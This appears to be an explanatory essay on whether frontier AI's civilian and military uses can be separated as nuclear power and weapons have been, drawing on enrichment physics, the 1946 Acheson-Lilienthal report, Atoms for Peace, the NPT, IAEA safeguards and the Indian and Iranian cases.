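# Why civilian and military uses are harder to separate in frontier AI than in nuclear technology

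## What is being compared, and what is the claim?

Nuclear technology and artificial intelligence are both dual-use, meaning that each has civilian and military applications. Nuclear fission supplies the energy for both power stations and atomic bombs. A frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models of its time, can draft a contract, help design a drug or sort intelligence reports for an army. Governments have largely treated the two uses of nuclear technology separately. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, most states renounced nuclear weapons but kept access to nuclear power. A similar arrangement for AI would require a military use that states could give up without losing the civilian uses, and some writers doubt that such a use exists.

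### Fission in a reactor and in a bomb

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus usually breaks into two lighter ones and releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. A reactor and a bomb differ in how many of those neutrons cause another fission. In a reactor running steadily, an average of one neutron from each fission does so. The others escape, or control rods and other materials absorb them, so the reactor produces heat at a constant rate. A bomb designer wants the number well above one. If it is two, the number of fissions doubles with each generation, which lasts roughly a hundredth of a microsecond. About eighty doublings split a kilogram of uranium, releasing enough energy to destroy a city.

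Natural uranium cannot be used in a bomb or in most reactors. Only about 0.7% of it is uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, today mostly by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges so that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts outward. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3 to 5%, while weapons designers prefer about 90%. No amount of reactor-grade uranium can produce a nuclear explosion. The other bomb material, plutonium, barely exists in nature. It forms inside reactors when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and a state that wants it has to dissolve the used fuel and separate the plutonium chemically, a process called reprocessing.

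Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes in an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that only two isotopes of two elements suit a weapon's core. The physics of the bomb could not be kept secret for long, so control has centred on the material. Through checks called safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, accounts for nuclear material in states without the bomb and sends inspectors to confirm that none is missing.

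### One model, many uses

A frontier model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers or more. The weights start out random. The developer has the model predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, and adjusts the weights after each error to make the next prediction slightly better. Predicting the next line of a chemistry paper or a court judgment takes some knowledge of chemistry or law, so the model develops a broad competence that nobody has aimed at a particular use. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, to work through long problems and to refuse certain requests.

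Developers bear most of this cost before they have a customer. Asked about energy use, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company Google DeepMind, said that training can take a lot of computing power but happens only once, after which the model is relatively cheap to deploy (quoted in ITPro). That simplifies somewhat, since developers keep training successors, and serving a popular model to millions of people is expensive in total. But training still comes before deployment, so a developer can pay for all of it without deciding whether the buyer will be a bank or an air force.

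The buyer decides later what task the model will do. The simplest way to set the task is to give the model a written instruction. A buyer can also connect the model to its own documents and software, or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on examples of the task. The model's weights are still a file that can be copied, so a company can run one copy for schoolchildren and another for a defence ministry without either using up the other. By contrast, a kilogram of uranium in a reactor cannot also be used in a warhead.

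### Who makes the comparison

Heads of AI companies have made the comparison most publicly, usually with the IAEA in mind. In May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote with two colleagues that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA* quotes the passage, which proposes an authority with power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Altman returned to the idea at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). In a *Financial Times* article that July, summarised by SiliconANGLE (2026), the agency was one of three models for a US-led forum, alongside aviation safety rules and international financial standards.

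Hassabis was more tentative from the start. In an October 2023 interview with the *Guardian*, which OODA Loop excerpted, he suggested starting with a scientific body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, followed by a shared research laboratory like CERN, and then "maybe there's some kind of equivalent one day of the IAEA". By July 2026 he had changed models. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposed a standards body like FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of American stockbrokers. He compared human-level AI to the discovery of electricity or fire and did not mention the IAEA. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared the two plans that month and found that they were similar on the need for outside testing but differed on the institution. The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026), published in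 October, still used the nuclear industry as a reference point.

Someone could want an IAEA for AI and also believe that civilian and military AI are impossible to tell apart. The IAEA inspects to check that material declared for peaceful use stays in peaceful use. The AI version that OpenAI proposed in 2023 would inspect any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, whatever the project was for.

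Scholars use the comparison in more varied ways. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, and sorted them by the problem they address. Some are about whether scientists who saw a dangerous technology coming could have slowed it down between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945. Others draw on Cold War strategy, including one that adapts mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each power holds back from a bid for dominance because rivals could attack its AI infrastructure. Others propose international institutions and treaties, and in these the IAEA is constantly discussed and criticized. A newer group covers domestic regulation, drawing on the safety rules, liability law and incident reporting of nuclear power, and has little to do with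 weapons.

Hatz's main finding is that many uses of the nuclear comparison do not require the two technologies to be alike. People can use terms from nuclear strategy, such as deterrence, stability and arms control, to describe both how AI competition resembles the Cold War and how it differs. Nuclear history also offers warnings. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, failed in part, on one account, because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to make the American lead permanent. A treaty that froze one country's lead in AI could provoke the same reaction. Statesmen also once seriously discussed giving an international authority control of atomic energy, which makes equally drastic proposals for AI harder to dismiss. Even a nuclear policy that would fail for AI is instructive if we can identify which difference between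 the technologies would make it fail.

How Hatz selected the works matters here. Hatz included only works that engage with a nuclear case and make recommendations for AI, so the 43 lean towards people who already thought it worthwhile to draw lessons for AI from nuclear cases. Hatz also excluded works that argue for extending existing treaties or law to particular AI applications such as weapons, so the review probably underrepresents military uses.

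### The claim in its strong form

Among critics of the analogy, Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, draw the sharpest contrast between civilian and military uses. They grant that both technologies depend on scarce physical inputs. A bomb needs enriched uranium or separated plutonium, and a frontier model needs large numbers of advanced chips, with the United States and China holding more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. But they argue that nuclear programmes, unlike AI, have "hard lines between peaceful and military use". A power station can run without anyone enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium, and the United States has based nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries on this separation. As Klyman and Piliero describe these arrangements, the partner receives fuel for light-water reactors, the common type cooled by ordinary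 water, and agrees not to enrich uranium.

They find no equivalent in AI, where "no narrow capability or 'mode' separates peaceful and harmful AI systems." A system that helps a chemist find a drug could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and a tool that writes mass emails for a business could write disinformation. Hassabis made the same point in an interview with Perrigo (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. He called AI a "dual purpose technology" and said that people using these systems to look for cures could end up finding toxins.

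Klyman and Piliero overstate the nuclear side of the contrast when they write that bomb-grade enrichment and reprocessing have no peaceful purpose. Some countries reprocess used fuel to make more reactor fuel, and many research reactors have run on highly enriched uranium. On the AI side, their examples concern harmful use, which is not the same as military use. A terrorist's use of a neurotoxin is harmful but not military, and much of what armies do with software, such as scheduling repairs, is harmless in itself. Even if a model has no harmful "mode", an observer might still be able to tell whether a soldier or a civilian was using it.

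The argument that people build on this contrast contains three separate claims, and they do not stand or fall together.

One version of the claim is that the same object serves both uses. For AI, the object might be the weights, the chips, the data centre or the training method, and the answer could differ among them. If a defence ministry fine-tunes a model on secret data and connects it to targeting software, the result shares a base model with the public version, but an inspector might reasonably call it a different object. Nuclear technology has the same ambiguity. A reactor is easy to tell from a bomb, but a centrifuge can enrich uranium for either. Arms control scholars use the term "distinguishability" for how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and "integration" for how widely a technology has spread within the armed forces and the civilian economy.

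Another claim is that private money funds frontier AI. Klyman and Piliero report that firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments built two. Participants at a February 2026 meeting convened by the Federation of American Scientists in Washington drew the same contrast. According to the federation's account, the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, cost under $50 billion, while current investment in AI data centres is over $400 billion. A government can end a weapons programme by cutting its budget if it is the only funder, but technology funded by customers and investors keeps improving whether or not any defence ministry wants it. This argument applies only to the frontier model, since somebody still has to pay to turn it into a military system.

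The last claim is that states therefore cannot renounce military AI. Renunciation here means a decision not to acquire or use a military technology that is within reach. Klyman and Piliero do not go this far. The claim follows only if a state cannot give up one use of a technology without physically separating it from the uses it wants to keep. Nuclear history casts some doubt on that premise, because a state with a large civilian nuclear industry keeps some ability to build a bomb quickly, which specialists call latency, and still counts as having renounced the bomb. The scope of the renunciation also matters. Refusing AI altogether would be something like refusing electricity, but a state could refuse only certain military uses while its schools and hospitals went on using AI. That is a smaller promise and perhaps a harder one for a rival to check.

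Klyman and Piliero's own remedies are of this smaller sort. They point to two agreements in which governments kept a technology but promised to limit how they used it. In 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi pledged not to steal intellectual property through cyber operations, though both countries remained able to do so. The Outer Space Treaty lets states build powerful space technology but forbids them to station nuclear weapons in orbit.

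## How far can a nuclear reactor be separated from a bomb?

A country can run a power reactor without being able to make a bomb, as long as it buys its fuel from abroad and nobody extracts plutonium from the used fuel. Making a uranium bomb requires an enrichment plant but no reactor, while making a plutonium bomb requires both a reactor and a plant to reprocess the used fuel.

### Uranium by enrichment level

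A few reactors can run on unenriched natural uranium, which is 0.7% uranium-235. *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (Holdren, 2026) gives the main example, Canada's CANDU design, which uses heavy water in place of ordinary water. Most power reactors use ordinary water, which absorbs more neutrons, so they need fuel enriched to 3 to 5%.

The 5% ceiling is an industry standard, and it has started to rise. In September 2026 the French company Framatome signed a contract to refuel an operating American reactor with uranium enriched above 5%, the first such contract according to World Nuclear News' *Framatome secures first contract for higher enriched fuel* (2026). Six weeks later, World Nuclear News' *Urenco USA marks first commercial LEU+ production* (2026) reported the West's first commercial batch of "LEU+", which is enriched to between 5 and 10%. Richer fuel lets a reactor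 run longer between refuelling stops. Some advanced reactors in development will need uranium enriched to between 10 and 20%, called high-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU.

Uranium enriched to 20% or more is officially called highly enriched uranium. Weapons designers prefer about 90%, but highly enriched uranium also fuels American submarines and aircraft carriers and some research reactors.

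The same machinery is used at every level of enrichment. Each centrifuge slightly raises the concentration of uranium-235 and passes the gas to the next one, so an operator who wants a higher level can put the product through more centrifuges. The American regulator has licensed every group of centrifuges at Urenco's plant in New Mexico to enrich uranium up to 10%.

### How much of the work is done at 4%

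Most of the effort of enriching uranium to 90% goes into reaching the 4% used in fuel. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. To make those seven 4% of the total, an ideal plant would have to remove 825 atoms of uranium-238. Removing another 140 would bring the uranium to 20%, and removing about 27 more would bring it to 90%.

Engineers measure the effort more exactly as separative work. An enrichment plant takes in a mass of feed (F) and divides it into a product (P), richer in uranium-235, and a waste stream called tails (W). If f, p and w are the fractions of uranium-235 in the three streams, the textbook formula, as given in MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001), is:

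S = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

The function V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture approaches pure uranium-235 or pure uranium-238. S therefore measures how much better sorted the uranium is when it leaves the plant than when it arrived. S is in kilograms, and one kilogram of separative work is called a separative work unit, or SWU. For many enrichment technologies, the energy and equipment required are proportional to S.

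Suppose a plant makes one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90% uranium-235 from natural uranium, which contains 0.711%, and leaves 0.3% in the tails with no other losses. As much uranium-235 must leave the plant as enters it, so the plant needs (0.9 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003), or about 218 kilograms of feed, and discards 217 kilograms as tails. Entering these masses in the formula gives 1.76 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or about 193 SWU.

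If the plant pauses enrichment at 4%, 20% or 60%, and each later step also leaves tails of 0.3%, the same calculation gives how much of the 193 SWU has already been done at each point.

| Uranium-235 | Material needed to make 1 kg at 90% | Work already done | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.711% (natural) | 218 kg | 0 SWU | 0% |
| 4% | 24.2 kg | 128 SWU | 66% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 174 SWU | 90% |
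| 60% | 1.5 kg | 188 SWU | 98% |
| 90% | 1 kg | 193 SWU | 100% |

Other published figures for 4% run as high as 74% because they treat the tails differently. If the later steps strip their tails only to the natural level of 0.711%, and the operator feeds that uranium back in at the start, the total stays at 193 SWU but the shares become 74%, 92% and 98%. The first step then accounts for more of the work because it has to produce more 4% material. Holdren's own example, which goes from 5% fuel to 93% with 0.3% tails throughout, gives a share of 71%. Goldston (2026), in *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, calculated that taking Iran's 60% uranium to 90% would add only about 1% to the work already done.

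These shares show why the capacity of an enrichment plant matters more than the level at which it is currently running. Holdren estimates that fueling one large power reactor takes about 2,900 modern centrifuges, and that the same machines could enrich enough uranium for 15 or more bombs a year. The shares do not show how soon a state could have a bomb, because it still needs a large enough stock of low-enriched uranium, has to run it through the plant again, possibly in front of inspectors, and then has to build a weapon.

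### Where the 20% line came from

The 20% enrichment boundary is slightly older than the IAEA, which now applies it. *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium* (Brown and Glaser, 2016) traces the boundary to a 1954 memorandum by Lawrence Hafstad, director of reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission. The United States was preparing to export research reactors, and a policy directive required that their fuel be "of less than weapons grade", but nobody had officially determined where weapons grade began.

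Hafstad considered uranium enriched to 10% safe in any quantity. But research reactors work better on richer fuel, and American ones ran on weapons-grade uranium. Hafstad estimated that a foreign buyer using 20% fuel would need only about a fifth to a quarter more uranium-235 than an American operator and would give up little in cost or usefulness. Making a weapon from 20% fuel would "require the utmost ingenuity", but Hafstad did not rule it out, and so recommended allowing this fuel only if no country held more than a fixed amount.

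Officials soon dropped the limit on quantity, because the reactors American companies were selling needed more fuel than Hafstad had assumed. In 1958 they dropped the limit on enrichment too, and over the next twenty years the United States exported almost 18 tons of highly enriched uranium for research reactors. The Soviet Union was doing much the same. According to *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2025), the two powers used reactors to win allies and sent weapons-grade fuel to about forty countries that had no bomb. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, led exporters to restore the 20% limit on enrichment, but not the limit on quantity.

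The IAEA's safeguards rules also draw the line at 20% enrichment. The agency's table, reproduced in Moore (2025), *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, classes uranium at 20% or above as "direct use" material and anything below as "indirect use", meaning it would need further enrichment before it could go into a weapon. The line affects how heavily the material must be guarded, too. According to *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, neither American nor international rules put HALEU, which is below 20%, in the most sensitive category, however much of it is in one place.

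There is also a technical argument for keeping research reactor fuel near 20% enrichment. Fuel with less uranium-235 contains more uranium-238, some of which turns into plutonium, so lowering the enrichment reduces the proliferation risk from the uranium but increases the risk from plutonium. *On the Proliferation Potential of Uranium Fuel for Research Reactors* (Glaser, 2006) evaluates both risks across a range of enrichment levels.

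That argument is harder to apply to power reactors, which would use HALEU by the ton. In June 2024, Scott Kemp and four colleagues argued in *Science* that uranium enriched above about 12% could be used in a practical weapon, and they proposed lowering the civilian limit to 10 or 12%. Union of Concerned Scientists staff, who publicised the article, noted that many of the planned reactors would use fuel enriched to just under 20%, the riskiest part of the range. In *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, Cosgrove and Read (2024) objected that Kemp's group had almost completely dismissed the burden a lower limit would place on reactor designers. They argued that the right limit depends on weighing that burden against the risk.

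Experts disagree on the enrichment level at which an explosion becomes possible in theory. Holdren puts it at about 20% and IPFM at about 6%. In January 2025, Jill Hruby, then head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American nuclear warheads, announced plans for a study by the National Academies. In *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks* (2025), she listed the type of reactor and the fuel's quantity, form and enrichment as relevant. Hafstad had also considered enrichment and quantity together.

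So the 20% enrichment threshold is a convention, chosen as a compromise between reactor performance and risk. It has still been useful because inspectors can measure enrichment and governments have written the number into their rules. It is reasonable to hope that a numerical threshold for AI would be similarly useful.

### The plutonium route

Almost any power reactor unavoidably makes plutonium. The first isotope to form is plutonium-239. If the fuel stays in the reactor, some of that plutonium absorbs more neutrons and becomes heavier isotopes, which weapons designers prefer to avoid.

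The plutonium's composition depends on how long the fuel stays in the reactor. An operator who wants weapons-grade plutonium, about 93% plutonium-239, takes the fuel out early and wastes much of the energy in it. A power company leaves the fuel in far longer and usually ends up with plutonium that is less than 80% plutonium-239. American officials call this reactor-grade and anything in between fuel-grade.

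The US Department of Energy, which designs and builds American warheads, concluded in *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997) that reactor-grade plutonium is "weapons-usable", both for advanced nuclear states and for unsophisticated newcomers. This contradicts the occasional claim that such plutonium is useless for bombs, although it is less convenient to design with and to handle. The only mixture the department ruled out was nearly pure plutonium-238, which is not what power stations produce.

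The US Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium*, released in 1994, confirms that a successful nuclear test in Nevada in 1962 used reactor-grade plutonium. The test is weaker evidence about power stations than it sounds, because the United States recognised only two grades of plutonium in 1962, and "reactor-grade" included what is now called fuel-grade. The device may therefore have contained purer plutonium than ordinary used fuel does. The 1997 conclusion is better evidence, since it covers all grades and comes from an organisation with access to the classified work.

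States with a choice have nonetheless avoided reactor-grade plutonium. The US Department of Energy noted in 1997 that every country with plutonium weapons had made weapons-grade material for them, and that in the 1980s the United States considered spending billions of dollars on a plant to upgrade reactor-grade plutonium. This is consistent with the finding that both kinds work in a bomb. A government planning an arsenal over decades will pay for the more convenient material, while one in a hurry that has only power-station plutonium might use it. The IAEA applies the same safeguards to both kinds.

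The used fuel around the plutonium protects it more than its grade does. Plutonium makes up only about 1% of that fuel, and the rest includes fission products so radioactive that workers have to handle the fuel by remote control behind heavy shielding. Nobody can use the plutonium in a bomb until a reprocessing plant has separated it. Reprocessing uses chemistry rather than centrifuges, but Holdren judges it more demanding, more dangerous and harder to hide than enrichment.

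Reprocessing separates plutonium from used fuel, which removes a barrier to weapons use even when the purpose is peaceful. France separates plutonium on a large scale to make new reactor fuel, and the separated material still needs guarding. A country with reactors but no reprocessing plant may own tons of plutonium in used fuel and be unable to extract any of it.

### "Safe" and "dangerous" activities in 1946

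American officials tried to work out how to separate civilian from military uses of nuclear technology less than a year after Hiroshima, before any nuclear power station existed. Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, which relied on a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. Their *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) is usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

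*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that an international authority own the dangerous nuclear activities and leave the safe ones to nations and companies. It argued that inspection could not be relied on if nations ran all their own nuclear plants. An activity was dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and making the weapon. By this test, the dangerous activities included uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium-producing reactors, plants that separate plutonium, and research on explosives. Safe activities could not physically contribute to a bomb, whatever the operator intended. Radioactive tracers for medicine and small research reactors easily met this standard.

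Power stations were the difficult case. For these the board relied on "denaturing", which meant mixing the uranium-235 or plutonium with something that spoiled it for explosives but left it usable as fuel, much as distillers add a poison to industrial alcohol. The additive had to be another isotope of the same element, uranium-238 for uranium or plutonium-240 for plutonium, because a chemist could remove anything else. A nation could then run power reactors on denatured fuel from the international authority. The board thought that a nation that seized this fuel might need two or three years to produce a small number of weapons.

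Even on these terms, the safe part of the industry would have depended on dangerous plants for its denatured fuel. The board calculated that about half of all atomic power would have to remain an international monopoly.

Denaturing failed for different reasons with uranium and plutonium. Denatured uranium can't produce a nuclear explosion, but an enrichment plant can remove the denaturant. In 1946 enrichment was done at Oak Ridge, one of the largest industrial sites in the world, and the board expected that removing the denaturant would take a smaller plant but still a major effort. Centrifuges later made enrichment possible in much smaller buildings, and enriching uranium to 4% for reactor fuel already takes two-thirds of the work needed to reach weapons grade. The denaturant in plutonium is very hard to remove, but the Department of Energy concluded that reactor-grade plutonium can be used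 in a bomb, so a weapons designer does not need to remove it.

The board called power reactors safe provided that they held no additional uranium that could turn into plutonium. But the denaturant, uranium-238, itself turns into plutonium, and it makes up about 95% of the fuel in an ordinary reactor today. Most of the world's nuclear power stations would therefore probably not have met the 1946 definition of safe.

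The board had warned that new methods might make denatured material usable, and that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed". Denaturing did not make national nuclear industries harmless, but diluting uranium is still useful for reducing stocks of highly enriched material, and the United States makes some of its reactor fuel that way.

### Between reactors and fuel plants

Two entries on the board's list of dangerous activities, enrichment and plutonium separation, have held up much better than denaturing. They provide the most usable dividing line in nuclear technology, with reactors on one side and enrichment and reprocessing plants on the other. A government can promise not to have enrichment or reprocessing plants and still generate nuclear power, as partners of the United States have done under the agreements that Klyman and Piliero describe. Observers know what to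 look for, although a small centrifuge plant is easier to hide than a reactor.

However, the line does not separate civilian from military uses. An enrichment plant that makes only reactor fuel is entirely civilian, but it falls on the dangerous side. There is no further physical boundary inside such a plant, so agreed limits and inspections have to restrain the operator.

Some reactors serve both civilian and military purposes. Two reactors of the Tennessee Valley Authority supply electricity to the public and also produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that increases the power of American warheads. According to GAO's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026), an audit for the US Congress, the uranium for these reactors must be "unobligated", which means free of any promise to a foreign country that the material or the equipment used to process it will serve only peaceful purposes. The United States has had no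 enrichment plant that meets this condition since 2013. Urenco's plant in New Mexico makes the right kind of uranium, but with foreign technology. NNSA is therefore using old stocks while it develops separate enrichment capacity for national security, at an estimated cost of about $140 billion through 2105. A cylinder of 4% uranium from New Mexico could be physically identical to one from the old stocks, but only the one from the old stocks could fuel the reactors that make tritium.

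## What did Atoms for Peace trade, and did the trade hold?

Atoms for Peace was an American programme, announced in 1953, to help other countries use nuclear energy for civilian purposes. Most recipients got this help first and made no general promise to forgo nuclear weapons until the Non-Proliferation Treaty, fifteen years later. The eventual result was roughly the bargain people often describe, in which the recipients gave up the bomb in exchange for civilian help.

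### Fuel first, promises later

The Soviet Union and Britain had already tested bombs when President Dwight Eisenhower gave the *Atoms for Peace Speech* (1953) to the UN General Assembly, and he expected the knowledge to reach other nations, "possibly all others". He proposed that the nuclear powers contribute uranium and fissile material to a bank run by a new international agency, which would shrink their stockpiles as the bank grew. The agency would guard the material and distribute it for medicine, farming and above all electricity in "the power-starved areas of the world". Eisenhower saw it as an advantage that work could begin without the "irritations and mutual suspicions" of negotiating worldwide inspection. He did not ask the countries receiving the material to renounce anything.

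The agency opened in 1957 as the IAEA, but the bank hardly came into being. The United States and the Soviet Union preferred to deal directly with friendly governments. The American stockpile grew from about 1,200 warheads in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960. The IAEA did not open a fuel reserve of its own until 2019, in Kazakhstan, for states whose normal supply fails. The 1953 offer of help survived, and the agency's statute required it to ensure, as far as it could, that its help did not serve "any military purpose".

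The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), turned the help into an exchange. It separates states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 from all others. Under Article II, the other states promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices". Under Article III, they accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities, and every member promises to export nuclear material and specialised equipment to them only under safeguards. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and information. The five nuclear-armed states kept their arsenals and promised, in Article VI, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. They gained a world with fewer nuclear-armed rivals,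 while the other states gained some assurance that their neighbours were also promising not to acquire nuclear weapons.

These articles forbid nuclear explosives, whether civilian or military, but allow other military uses. A state without the bomb may build a nuclear-powered submarine, and the standard safeguards agreement lets it withdraw the fuel from inspection while it does so. The ban includes "peaceful" nuclear explosives, which engineers at the time hoped to use for digging canals and harbours, because such a device is physically a bomb.

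### How inspectors keep count

Safeguards begin with a declaration. The state lists all its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the designs of its nuclear plants, and inspectors compare the designs with the buildings. After that, each plant keeps accounts much as a warehouse does. It records what arrives and what leaves, takes stock periodically, and reports the results through its government. The agency then works out a figure for each part of the plant:

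Material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Inspectors visit to check that the entries are accurate. They count fuel assemblies by serial number, weigh cylinders, measure enrichment from the uranium's gamma rays, and send samples to a laboratory. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved the material. Inspectors call this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge", and if they lose it, they may have to measure everything again.

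The agency judges the size of a gap against the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out that a bomb could be made. That amount is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched below 20%. The agency also aims to detect a loss sooner when the material is closer to being usable in a weapon. Its targets are about a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still in used fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

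Counting works best at power stations, where the fuel comes in large, numbered assemblies. It is harder in plants that handle powders, liquids and gases. If a reprocessing plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and can measure it only to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors at such a plant cannot rely on the accounts alone, so they also watch the process.

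Accounting also cannot find material that a state never declared. Miller (2017) recounts in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely unnoticed after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the Gulf War of 1991 ended the programme. American intelligence had wrongly focused on reactors. A 1983 CIA report found no identifiable weapons programme and judged that Iraq would need a foreign reactor, preferably a power reactor. In 1997 the IAEA responded to the Iraqi case with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement under which states declare more and inspectors can visit more places at short notice.

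The United States adds conditions of its own. Section 123 of its Atomic Energy Act requires a cooperation agreement before American companies can export reactors or fuel. Since 1978, a partner without the bomb has had to accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities. It also has to promise not to use American supplies for explosives or any other military purpose, a stricter promise than the treaty requires. It needs American consent before it transfers the supplies, enriches the uranium further or reprocesses the used fuel. If it tests a bomb, the United States can demand the supplies back.

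Most of these agreements, however, contain no general promise never to enrich, so Klyman and Piliero's description fits only the strictest. The best known is the 2009 agreement in which the United Arab Emirates renounced enrichment and reprocessing on its territory. American officials called this the "Gold Standard", but other partners have resisted it. According to the publisher's summary of Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (2012), the United States had "hardly been 'steadfast'" in opposing the spread of enrichment and reprocessing plants.

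### India's "peaceful" explosion

The promises at issue when India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 were older and looser than the treaty, which India never joined. In 1956 Canada agreed to build India a research reactor at Trombay, near Bombay, and the United States agreed to sell about 19 tonnes of heavy water for it. Because the reactor, known as CIRUS, used heavy water, it could run on natural uranium, which India could make into fuel itself. It could also produce enough weapons-grade plutonium for roughly one bomb a year.

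India promised Canada that it would use the reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes, and the American heavy-water contract contained a similar phrase. Neither supplier defined "peaceful" or secured effective inspections, and the IAEA did not yet exist. In the mid-1960s India opened a reprocessing plant at Trombay and began separating plutonium from the reactor's used fuel, using chemistry that the United States had published as part of Atoms for Peace.

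Both suppliers warned India in advance. In 1970 the United States told India that it would regard a nuclear explosion using plutonium made with American heavy water as a breach of the contract. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau of Canada wrote to Prime Minister Indira Gandhi along the same lines in 1971. India did not accept their reading. On 18 May 1974 its scientists set off a device containing about 6 kilograms of CIRUS plutonium under the desert at Pokhran, and the government called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The term was somewhat plausible at the time, since the United States had spent years testing nuclear explosives for excavation and gas extraction. But Raja Ramanna, who led the Indian project, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb.

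Canada suspended its nuclear cooperation with India within days. In 1975 seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London, and they became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They needed a separate forum partly because France, which took part, had not joined the treaty. Their guidelines, published in 1978, required safeguards on exports and an explicit promise from buyers not to use the exports in any nuclear explosive, and called for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. The same year, as Miller notes, the United States began requiring its customers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, including those that other countries had supplied. The group adopted that rule in 1992.

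The suppliers had fixed the weaknesses that India exposed, but in 2008, at American urging, the group exempted India itself from the 1992 rule. India could then buy reactors and fuel for its civilian plants while keeping its weapons and remaining outside the treaty.

### Iran and the limits of inspection

Iran did join the treaty, in 1970, and says that Article IV gives it a right to enrich uranium. The article does not mention enrichment, and American governments have often disputed Iran's reading. The IAEA and Western governments say that Iran ran an organised nuclear weapons programme until 2003, which Iran denies. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, in exchange for relief from sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018. Iran began exceeding the limits the next year and reached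 60% enrichment in 2021. Inspectors could still measure much of what Iran was doing, so other governments knew how far it had exceeded the limits.

Inspectors know much less now. Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing that morning. The United States later joined in. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), inspectors have never seen the Isfahan plant, and the agency does not know exactly where it is or whether it holds nuclear material. The 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that the war brought further strikes on nuclear facilities.

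The largest gap in the inspectors' knowledge concerns Iran's uranium enriched to 60%. The IAEA last estimated the stock at 440.9 kilograms, which contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Inspectors should normally check such material every month. They have been unable to verify it since June 2025, according to an Associated Press report published by Naharnet as *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). According to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026), the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained in November that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge about the stock for a year and a half.

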